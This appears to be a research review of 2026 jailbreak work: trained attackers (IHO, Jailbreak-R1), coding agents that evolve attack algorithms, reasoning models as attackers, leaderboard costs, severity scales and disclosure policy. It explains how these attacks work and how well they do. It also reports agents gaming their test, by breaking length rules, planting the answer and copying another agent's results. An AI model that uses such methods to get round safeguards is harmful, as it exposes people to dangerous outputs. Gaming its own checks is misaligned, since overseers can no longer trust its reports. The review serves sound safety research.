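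Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on about 65% of HarmBench requests, averaged over eight models, while AutoDAN-Turbo reached 52%, TAP 46% and PAIR 42%. The results ranged from 36% on Claude 3.5 to 89.5% on Vicuna. The lead calls for some caution because the training requests included some from HarmBench, so the attacker may have practised on test requests. TAP also scored only 37.5% on GPT-4o here, compared with 94% in its own paper.

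Extra training on Llama 2 improved Jailbreak-R1's success rate on that model by only 3.8% and reduced it on Llama 3 by 4.3%. The attacker learned from replies during training, but in use it writes each prompt without seeing the reply to the last one, whereas PAIR revises its prompt after every reply.

### Learning from ranked prompts

Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), which *All you need to break LLMs* introduces, trains an attacker on the target's answers with a simpler procedure. It came out in June 2026, and its researchers later revised it. If A_θ(x | b) is the probability that an attacker with weights θ writes prompt x for request b, the goal is to find the weights that maximise

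(1/N) Σ E[J(b, y)], summed over N requests, with x drawn from A_θ(x | b) and y from P(y | x).

This is the expected judge score introduced at the start of the report, averaged over many requests and the prompts the attacker writes for them. The attacker can't compute the gradient of this score without the target's weights, so IHO trains on comparisons between prompts instead.

In each round, the attacker writes many prompts, the target answers them, and a judge scores the answers. IHO pairs high-scoring prompts with low-scoring ones for the same request. For example, if the attacker writes four prompts asking the bakery chatbot for its recipe and the answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the first and last prompts could form a pair. If all four answers scored close to 0, no prompt would pass the minimum score, and the request would supply no pairs that round. The attacker could still improve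 on that request by learning from others, because the same model writes the prompts for all of them.

The update uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that developers normally use to train chat models on people's preferences. For a preferred prompt x⁺ and a rejected prompt x⁻, the loss is

−log σ(β · [log(A_θ(x⁺)/A₀(x⁺)) − log(A_θ(x⁻)/A₀(x⁻))]),

where A₀ is the attacker before training, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β controls how strongly the loss holds the attacker to its starting point. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, if the attacker has become twice as likely to write x⁺ and half as likely to write x⁻, the loss is 0.22. Every probability in the formula comes from the attacker model, so black-box access to the target is enough. The scored pairs can also be reused many times within a round, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning keeps asking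 the target for new answers.

The attacker is a diffusion language model, which can fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. An earlier attack called Inpainting, which involved no further training, gave the model the start of a compliant answer and had it fill in a prompt that could have led to that answer. IHO starts from Inpainting, so comparing the two shows what the training added.

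### What the training gained

The main comparison used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, 60 for training and 40 held out. Each attack except PAIR's standard version received 512 answers from the target per request, and an answer counted as a success if StrongREJECT scored it above 0.8. The table gives success rates as percentages and names the best rival in each case.

| Target | Best rival, training requests | IHO | Best rival, held-out requests | IHO |
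|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92 (Jailbreak-R1) | 87 | 88 (Jailbreak-R1) | 97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with a detector | 38 (Jailbreak-R1) | 55 | 55 (Jailbreak-R1) | 65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73 (Best-of-N) | 73 | 72 (Best-of-N) | 80 |
| Circuit breakers | 32 (Inpainting) | 62 | 25 (Inpainting) | 72 |
| Circuit breakers with a detector | 13 (Inpainting) | 35 | 20 (Inpainting) | 57 |
| Latent adversarial training | 22 (Jailbreak-R1) | 55 | 38 (Jailbreak-R1) | 45 |
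| Continuous adversarial training | 42 (Jailbreak-R1) | 57 | 45 (Jailbreak-R1) | 53 |

IHO gained little on models with no added defence, where several attacks already worked. Its lead was largest against circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's processing when it starts to produce harmful content. On the held-out requests, its leads against the two adversarially trained models were only about three requests out of 40, so they could easily be luck.

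The equal budget of 512 answers also favours IHO because it excludes the answers IHO used in training, roughly 1,500 for each of the 60 requests going by the study's settings. GCG used many extra evaluations too, but the researchers ran the published Jailbreak-R1 model without retraining it for each target. The table therefore shows that an attacker trained on a defence beats a ready-made one, but not whether IHO's training method is better than that of Guo and colleagues.

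IHO's optimisation seems to make each attempt more likely to succeed, which many searches fail to do. On Qwen 2.5 7B, most of the attacker's prompts scored near zero at first, but high scores became common as training went on, which repetition alone can't explain.

An attacker trained on one model can also be used against another. IHO transferred best between models of similar robustness. Attackers trained on weakly defended models did badly against strongly defended ones, and those trained on strongly defended models did worse against weak ones than attackers trained on weak models. The researchers also tested GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model served behind a content filter, which they chose after OpenAI suspended their account during early tests. With 128 attempts per request, an attacker trained on an open Qwen model succeeded on 92.5% of requests and one trained on GLM itself on 85%,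 compared with 27.5% for Inpainting and 22.5% for Jailbreak-R1. The researchers suspect that Qwen was a better training target because attacks on it succeeded more often, which gave the attacker more successes to learn from.

### Whether the gain is real harm

The researchers used StrongREJECT both to guide IHO's training and to count its successes, so some of the gain could come from exploiting that judge. They therefore rescored the held-out results with the HarmBench judge. The table gives success rates in per cent before training (Inpainting) and after it (IHO).

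| Target | StrongREJECT: before | After | HarmBench: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 25 | 72 | 50 | 60 |
| Circuit breakers with a detector | 20 | 57 | 30 | 35 |
| Latent adversarial training | 23 | 45 | 33 | 53 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 23 | 53 | 28 | 53 |

For the last two models, the gain is roughly the same under both judges. For circuit breakers, it is 47 points under one judge and 10 under the other. Judge exploitation may explain part of the difference, but the judges also measure different things. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific answers, while HarmBench's judge scores whether the model tried to comply. If training turned vague answers into detailed ones, the StrongREJECT score would rise much more than the HarmBench score.

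Human labels could help settle this, but only one of the study's researchers supplied them. For each combination of attack and target they checked, the researcher read up to 100 flagged answers without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. The judge had flagged only 65 answers for Inpainting against circuit breakers, so the researcher read them all. The success rate fell from 22 of 60 requests to 7, so the judge's figure was 213% too high. IHO still did clearly better than Inpainting after a correction for false alarms. The direction of the result is therefore fairly credible, but a second annotator from outside the team would make its size more credible.

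The researchers also applied IHO's training to PAIR, with Llama 3 8B as the attacker model. Success rates rose on every target except circuit breakers. Against circuit breakers, the average score on the training requests rose from 0.07 to 0.31, but fewer answers passed the threshold of 0.8. The researchers suspect that the attacker had learned to make milder requests, which the target would at least partly answer.

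### Agents that rewrite the algorithm

IHO improves the model that writes prompts, while *Claudini* (March 2026, later revised) improves the search algorithm. It uses coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs and read the results. An agent receives the code and results of 33 existing attacks, writes a new variant, tests it with a fixed amount of compute, and uses the result to plan the next one. This is the usual loop of proposing and scoring, except that each candidate is a whole algorithm. The algorithms need the target's weights because they use its gradients.

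For most of the work, the agents had to find algorithms that would make a model write a short sequence of random tokens, rather than comply with a harmful request. A random sequence has no meaning for an algorithm to exploit, so the test measures how well the algorithm lowers the loss. The task also has a known solution, since a prompt could ask the model to repeat the sequence.

The researchers compared the agents with Optuna, a standard program for tuning settings, which they ran for 100 trials on each of the 25 best older methods, 2,500 in all. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 beat Optuna's best result with its sixth algorithm. The table gives the average loss on Qwen 2.5 7B, where lower is better.

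| Source of the algorithm | Loss on training sequences | Loss on new sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| GLM 5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Strongest older method, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Strongest older method, untuned | 3.78 | 4.02 |

Two of the four agents did far better than tuning, one did slightly better on new sequences, and one did worse. The successful algorithms also worked on prompt injection, against a model the agents had never worked on, though the agents had never worked on prompt injection either. Against this 70-billion-parameter Meta model, which was trained to resist prompt injection, the best algorithms from Opus and Kimi succeeded every time, while the best tuned older method succeeded 82% of the time.

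In a separate experiment, the agents worked directly on OpenAI's open safeguard model, using a single harmful request. Their best algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 held-out requests, compared with 47.5% for the older methods. A second, independent run reached 75% with a quite different algorithm, so the improvement doesn't depend on one lucky discovery. But the 80% and 75% are each the best held-out result among the algorithms from a run of 100 experiments. With only 40 requests, chance can move a success rate by about seven points, and picking the highest of many results favours the lucky ones. A fresh set of requests would probably give somewhat lower figures.

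The agents depended heavily on earlier research. When they started with only GCG and internet access instead of the full library of methods, Opus's best training loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and GPT-5.5's rose from 1.06 to 6.03. Opus found one older method online, but GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings. Even with the full library, the agents produced few new ideas, mainly ways to get a stalled search moving again. The researchers think a setup that allowed smaller experiments might produce more.

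The agents also exploited the test. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began to lower the reported loss by using a longer suffix than the rules allowed and by picking lucky random starting points. These tricks didn't help on the held-out requests. GPT-5.5 found that putting the required sequence into the search's starting text gave a loss of 0.04 without improving the algorithm. It also looked up the solutions of another agent running on the same computers. The researchers stopped that run and resumed it from an earlier point. Anyone testing a defence with such agents would need to watch for similar behaviour, or they might mistake a trick for a successful attack.

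### Reasoning models as attackers

Some language models can attack others without being trained to. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested four reasoning models as attackers. Such models work through a problem in hidden notes before they answer. Each received written instructions and a harmful goal, then held a ten-turn conversation with a target. Unlike in PAIR, the target saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could build up to its request.

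The study paired each of four attackers with each of nine targets and ran one conversation per pair for each of 70 requests, for a total of 2,520 conversations. Three language models, two of which were also targets, scored every answer from 0 to 5, with 5 for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. The reported success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests drew a 5 in at least one conversation. But each request was tried in 36 conversations. If each conversation had an independent 10% chance of success, about 98% of the requests would succeed at least once. Between 2.3% and 7.9% of individual answers scored 5, depending on the type of request.

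The differences between models are more informative. The table shows the share of the 70 requests that led to a score of 5 at least once. It gives this share for each attacker across all nine targets, and for some targets across all four attackers.

| Attacker | Requests with a 5 | Target | Requests with a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | GPT-4o | 61% |
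| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | o4-mini | 34% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that these attacks require reasoning ability. As a control, they used DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason in this way, as the attacker on a sample of the requests, and only 4 of 900 answers scored 5. However, one model can't represent all non-reasoning models, and Qwen3 235B did badly even though it does reason. It often revealed its plan to the target, or left the attacker role and worked to prevent the jailbreak.

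The attackers also needed more human help than "autonomous" implies. The researchers had refined the instructions through extensive tests, and the attackers mostly used the strategies proposed in them. The attackers didn't seem able to succeed when given only a brief order to jailbreak the target. The scoring looks reasonably sound, since the researchers' own ratings of 100 random answers agreed closely with the judges' average. But the three judges agreed only moderately on exact scores, and the headline figure depends entirely on which answers got a 5.

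*SEMA-Auto* (October 2026) combines this approach with training. Its attacker learns both what to write next and when to stop, so it doesn't need a judge during the conversation. The paper reports the highest single-attempt success rate among the methods compared, with almost the fewest turns.

### Gradients or text

IHO's results seem at first to suggest that learning from text has overtaken gradient search. On the 60 training requests, GCG did almost as well as IHO against Qwen 2.5 7B, succeeding on 85% compared with IHO's 87%. Against circuit breakers, GCG never succeeded, while IHO reached 62%. GCG couldn't be used in the tests with a detector because it had no gradient through the whole system.

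But this was ordinary GCG, with an agreeing sentence as its target. Geisler and colleagues had already made GCG much more successful against circuit breakers by scoring whole answers. *Claudini* shows that agents can improve gradient methods much further, but its tests required a short exact output, so they don't show whether the new algorithms would draw long harmful answers from a chat model. Neither study includes a fair comparison, which would give the agents' algorithms a whole-answer objective and test them against IHO on the same defended models and requests.

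The choice between the two depends more on access than on which is stronger. An outsider attacking a filtered service has only text, and IHO shows that text can be enough to train on. A developer testing their own model has the weights and can run both methods. The methods also overlap. AmpleGCG learned to write suffixes from the results of gradient searches, and IHO also uses gradients, but computes them in its own attacker model, where the weights are available.

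### Whether to release the tools

The IHO paper and *Claudini* both propose that others use their tools as standard tests. The IHO paper points to image classifiers, where a shared set of attacks called AutoAttack made claims about defences comparable. Jailbreak research has no such set, so a developer can choose a weak attack and report a low success rate. Publishing attack models also makes comparison easier. The IHO paper could include Jailbreak-R1 in its comparison because Guo and colleagues had published their model, but it notes that the trained attacker of Nasr and colleagues isn't public.

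*Claudini* releases all of the agents' algorithms and argues that the attacks aren't a drastic advance, that they need the target's weights, and that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone publishes them. The second argument is weaker for the safeguard model, because its weights are public and developers can install it as a filter in front of another model. Someone could optimise a suffix on their own copy and send it to a service that uses the same filter, though they would still have to get the model behind the filter to comply.

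The IHO researchers plan to release the code and the trained attackers without restrictions, but not a collection of attack prompts, because anyone could use those without skill or computing power. They expect the release to add only marginal risk in practice. That is hard to reconcile with their results, in which IHO beat existing attacks by a wide margin on defended models and an attacker trained on an open model broke a commercial one. A trained attacker isn't much harder to use than a list of prompts, and it can write new prompts for requests the list doesn't cover.

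Hagendorff and colleagues, by contrast, share their instructions, requests and conversations only with researchers who give a good reason. The restriction probably hinders some people, since short instructions failed, but a determined attacker could write and refine their own. It also makes the study harder to check.

The case for releasing code is stronger than the case for releasing trained attackers. Someone testing a new defence needs the code to train an attacker on that defence, because IHO's attackers lose much of their strength against targets that are much more or less robust than the one they were trained on. A trained attacker saves testers some work and makes published results easier to reproduce, but it most helps people who lack both the skill and the computers to train one, a description that fits casual misusers better than research groups. Researchers could publish the code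 and give the trained attackers to testers on request. We don't know how much this would reduce misuse, because none of these studies measured what people with bad intentions could do with the tools.

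## Searches against deployed models in 2026

Most of the searches described so far ran against open models on the researchers' own computers, where the target doesn't change between queries and nobody monitors them. A company's live service may have undisclosed filters, and it can change without notice. Every query costs money, and the company can close the attacker's account.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the models it released in July. The model is trained to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers read its activations as it writes and pause a suspicious answer until a separate check clears or blocks it. Another classifier sends conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a reasoning model, which can also block the answer. An outsider whose prompt fails usually can't tell which layer stopped it,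 and so doesn't know what to change.

The target may also change during a search. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* covers a revised version of Sol with the same name, a month after the first version. If prompt A scored 3 before an update and prompt B scored 5 after it, B may be the better prompt, or the target may have become easier to attack. Updates also make published success rates out of date.

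The researchers who trained the attacker IHO compared it with only two rival methods on a commercial model, partly because of the cost of queries.

### When the tester loses the account

*All you need to break LLMs* reports that the IHO researchers lost their OpenAI account even though they had a research access grant for this kind of testing. They decided not to attack Anthropic's models "for similar reasons".

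The suspension may have been a safeguard working as intended. A researcher training an attacker sends thousands of harmful requests and keeps adjusting them, as a criminal would. OpenAI says it reviews accounts whose activity passes risk thresholds, and may restrict or ban them. It calls this a coarse tool and offers special access to vetted users, but the IHO researchers' grant didn't prevent their suspension.

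As a result, people outside these companies can't learn from the IHO study how well a trained attacker would do against OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Published results will tend to cover open models and services whose operators tolerate testing. A tester who stops early to avoid a ban may also report a low success rate that is due more to caution than to the model's resistance.

Testers also face legal uncertainty. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out that looking for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies. The promises that protect good-faith security researchers from legal action may not cover jailbreaks.

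### The AI Security Leaderboard

Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation that did test both companies' models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) reports FAR.AI's results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The tests used 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

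The researchers built each attack by combining some of 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. More than 100 million combinations were possible, so they drew 1,000 at random. An experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks systems to test them) assembled another 500, using the blocks that tend to work.

Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one or more of the five domains. To save money, they tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half. The remaining combinations had to succeed on half of another 24 requests, and then on 75% of the full 72.

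| Target | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 2%. The expert's attacks did best on the same models and domains as the random ones, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. The expert red-teamer knew what had worked before, which is a kind of feedback from earlier searches, but didn't tailor the attacks to any model.

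The test used almost no feedback. Timm and colleagues left out every attack that revises its prompt after observing the target, including GCG and the one-bit attack from the UK AI Security Institute, because running a separate search for each request would have cost too much. The leaderboard therefore measures resistance only to ready-made combinations, and Timm and colleagues expect the excluded attacks to do better against the strongest models.

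### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 is an average, which implies that the random search on Grok cost about $3,700 in total. Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak would spend:

cost ≈ price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried per success × a correction for near-copies.

The correction is needed because ten versions of one trick are harder to find than ten different tricks. Suppose a query costs two cents, and the attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and runs the 5% that pass on 95 more. The average is 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 queries, or 25.5 cents, per candidate. If one candidate in 100 works and the correction doubles the cost, the attacker should expect to spend about $51 to find one that works.

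By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 on Gemini. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is therefore wrong to say that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. It also lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24, but in the fuller estimate cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where the search found a universal jailbreak. The order of the models is more reliable, since it stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

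These figures include only the cost of queries for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They leave out other costs of an attack, such as replacing closed accounts.

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. A language model judged the responses, and compared with human labels on 600 of them, it counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes. If it missed successes equally often for every attack, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. The labelled sample included 200 responses from earlier Claude and GPT models, but none was a success, so the judge's miss rate on those models is unknown. The labels also don't show whether the harmful answers were accurate.

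### What a zero rules out

If 1,000 random combinations contain no universal jailbreak, the true share is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. That could still leave as many as 300,000 among 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues use this limit to estimate that finding one on Fable 5 or Sol would cost at least $14,200, and they give the same figure for Grok and Gemini in biology. A larger search that also found nothing would have raised this minimum without any change to the models.

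According to OpenAI, a different search of Sol, by the UK AI Security Institute, did find universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model looked for software flaws or developed ways to exploit them, and they didn't seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

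The institute had much more information than FAR.AI. It could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the safety monitor's reasoning and each classifier's verdict as it came in. Its testers could tell which layer had stopped an attempt and revise the attack, whereas FAR.AI's combinations were fixed in advance. FAR.AI also tested Sol in the week after OpenAI published the system card, and used single requests instead of long tasks. Any of these differences could explain FAR.AI's result of zero. The institute's result doesn't show that an outsider could break Sol in hours, because an outsider wouldn't have that information.

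The results were similar for the previous model, GPT-5.5. The institute developed a universal jailbreak for it in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and FAR.AI later found none. OpenAI had updated the safeguards after the institute's test, but the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration problem.

OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks of Sol, using optimisation and reinforcement learning among other methods. The search used more than 700,000 GPU hours. OpenAI measured the best attack by counting how many tasks the jailbroken model could complete in CyberGym, a test of skill with software vulnerabilities.

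| Condition | CyberGym tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, no blocking | 83.6% |
| Best jailbreak, no blocking | 83.0% |
| Best jailbreak, original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Best jailbreak, improved safeguards | 0% |

The first two rows show that the model kept almost all of its ability under this jailbreak, unlike under many of the older ones that Souly and colleagues studied. The 10% is also more worrying than it looks, because a task can take hundreds of steps and the attack has to get past the safeguards at every step. An attack with a 99% chance of passing each of 200 independent checks would complete only 13% of tasks.

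The final 0% applies to one attack that OpenAI had already studied and fixed, so it isn't the result of an adaptive test. OpenAI says it will keep running automated searches after launch.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A success rate counts all harmful answers equally, whether they repeat a textbook or give an expert something new. This became a practical problem in June 2026, when the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged cyber jailbreak that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe as narrow.

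ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), an aggregated news report, says that Amazon researchers found the jailbreak and that the Commerce Department responded with export controls. It adds that Anthropic introduced a classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the jailbreak. That figure, like OpenAI's 0%, is for a known attack.

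Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the model was available worldwide again by 3 July. Anthropic had set its cyber classifiers to block more borderline requests than on earlier models, which also stops some harmless work. It then published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks and argued that companies and governments had no agreed way to discuss how serious a jailbreak was.

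### Rating severity

Anthropic's draft covers only cyber jailbreaks and rates them from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released version 1.0 of a similar framework. Kumari's *Explained* lists the Forum's four factors, which closely match Anthropic's.

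| Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | What the attacker can do that they couldn't do before |
| Breadth | Capability scope | How wide a range of harmful tasks it opens up |
| Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment | How little effort it takes to use |
| Discoverability | Ease of discovery | How easily others could find or obtain it |

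Anthropic adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it if, for example, a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the rating is 0 whatever the other scores. A jailbreak that reliably gets the bakery chatbot to reveal its lemon cake recipe would therefore rate 0 if the recipe were already in a cookbook.

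Capability gain depends on when the jailbreak happens. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw just before that date would have been severe, but one that did so today would rate 0 because every scanner already detects the flaw.

Under the same rule, a jailbreak of a well-protected model receives a lower rating if attackers can already get the same help from a poorly protected one, because the jailbreak adds little. This is a fair estimate of the added risk, but it makes one developer's failure look less serious because another developer's model is poorly protected.

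Adding the scores also means that a dangerous jailbreak can get a lower rating because it is secret. A jailbreak that greatly helps experts but is known only to one trusted tester scores 0 for discoverability, and its rating could rise sharply as soon as someone leaks it.

Kumari reports that Microsoft thinks severity should depend on an incident's consequences, not just the technique. The same jailbreak may produce only bad text in a simple chatbot but expose customer records if the model can open a company's files. The four factors describe the jailbreak, so a company using the model would still have to work out what the jailbreak could do in its own systems. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026.

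Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues for a common scale despite such problems. CVSS is the standard severity score for software flaws. If developers will never eliminate jailbreaks, they need a way to decide which to fix first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also support the idea, but object that developers currently grade the reports they receive and have a reason to play down bad news. They want published criteria, appeals to independent experts, and scales for other dangers such as biological weapons.

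### Reporting a jailbreak

A rating is useful only if the developer hears about the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company behind Grok about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

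OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign agreements not to publish their findings without permission. Anthropic's agreement bans publication even after a fix. These agreements may also prevent testers from warning other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is unpaid, but anyone can submit a report without signing such an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have settled the timing with Anthropic.

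Google has argued that reporting programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They propose an independent organisation that would grade reports, alert every affected developer, and let the finder publish after a limited delay. A centre at Carnegie Mellon University has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. Gleave has an interest in the outcome, since FAR.AI tests models for developers before release, but the lack of reporting channels is publicly documented.

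The comparison with software works only if a fix removes the weakness. A software patch can do this, but blocking one jailbreak may leave similar prompts working, as the UK AI Security Institute expects with Sol. Even a general description of the jailbreak could then give someone else a good starting point for a search. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential and publish only a high-level account. That reduces the risk but makes the claim harder for other researchers to check.
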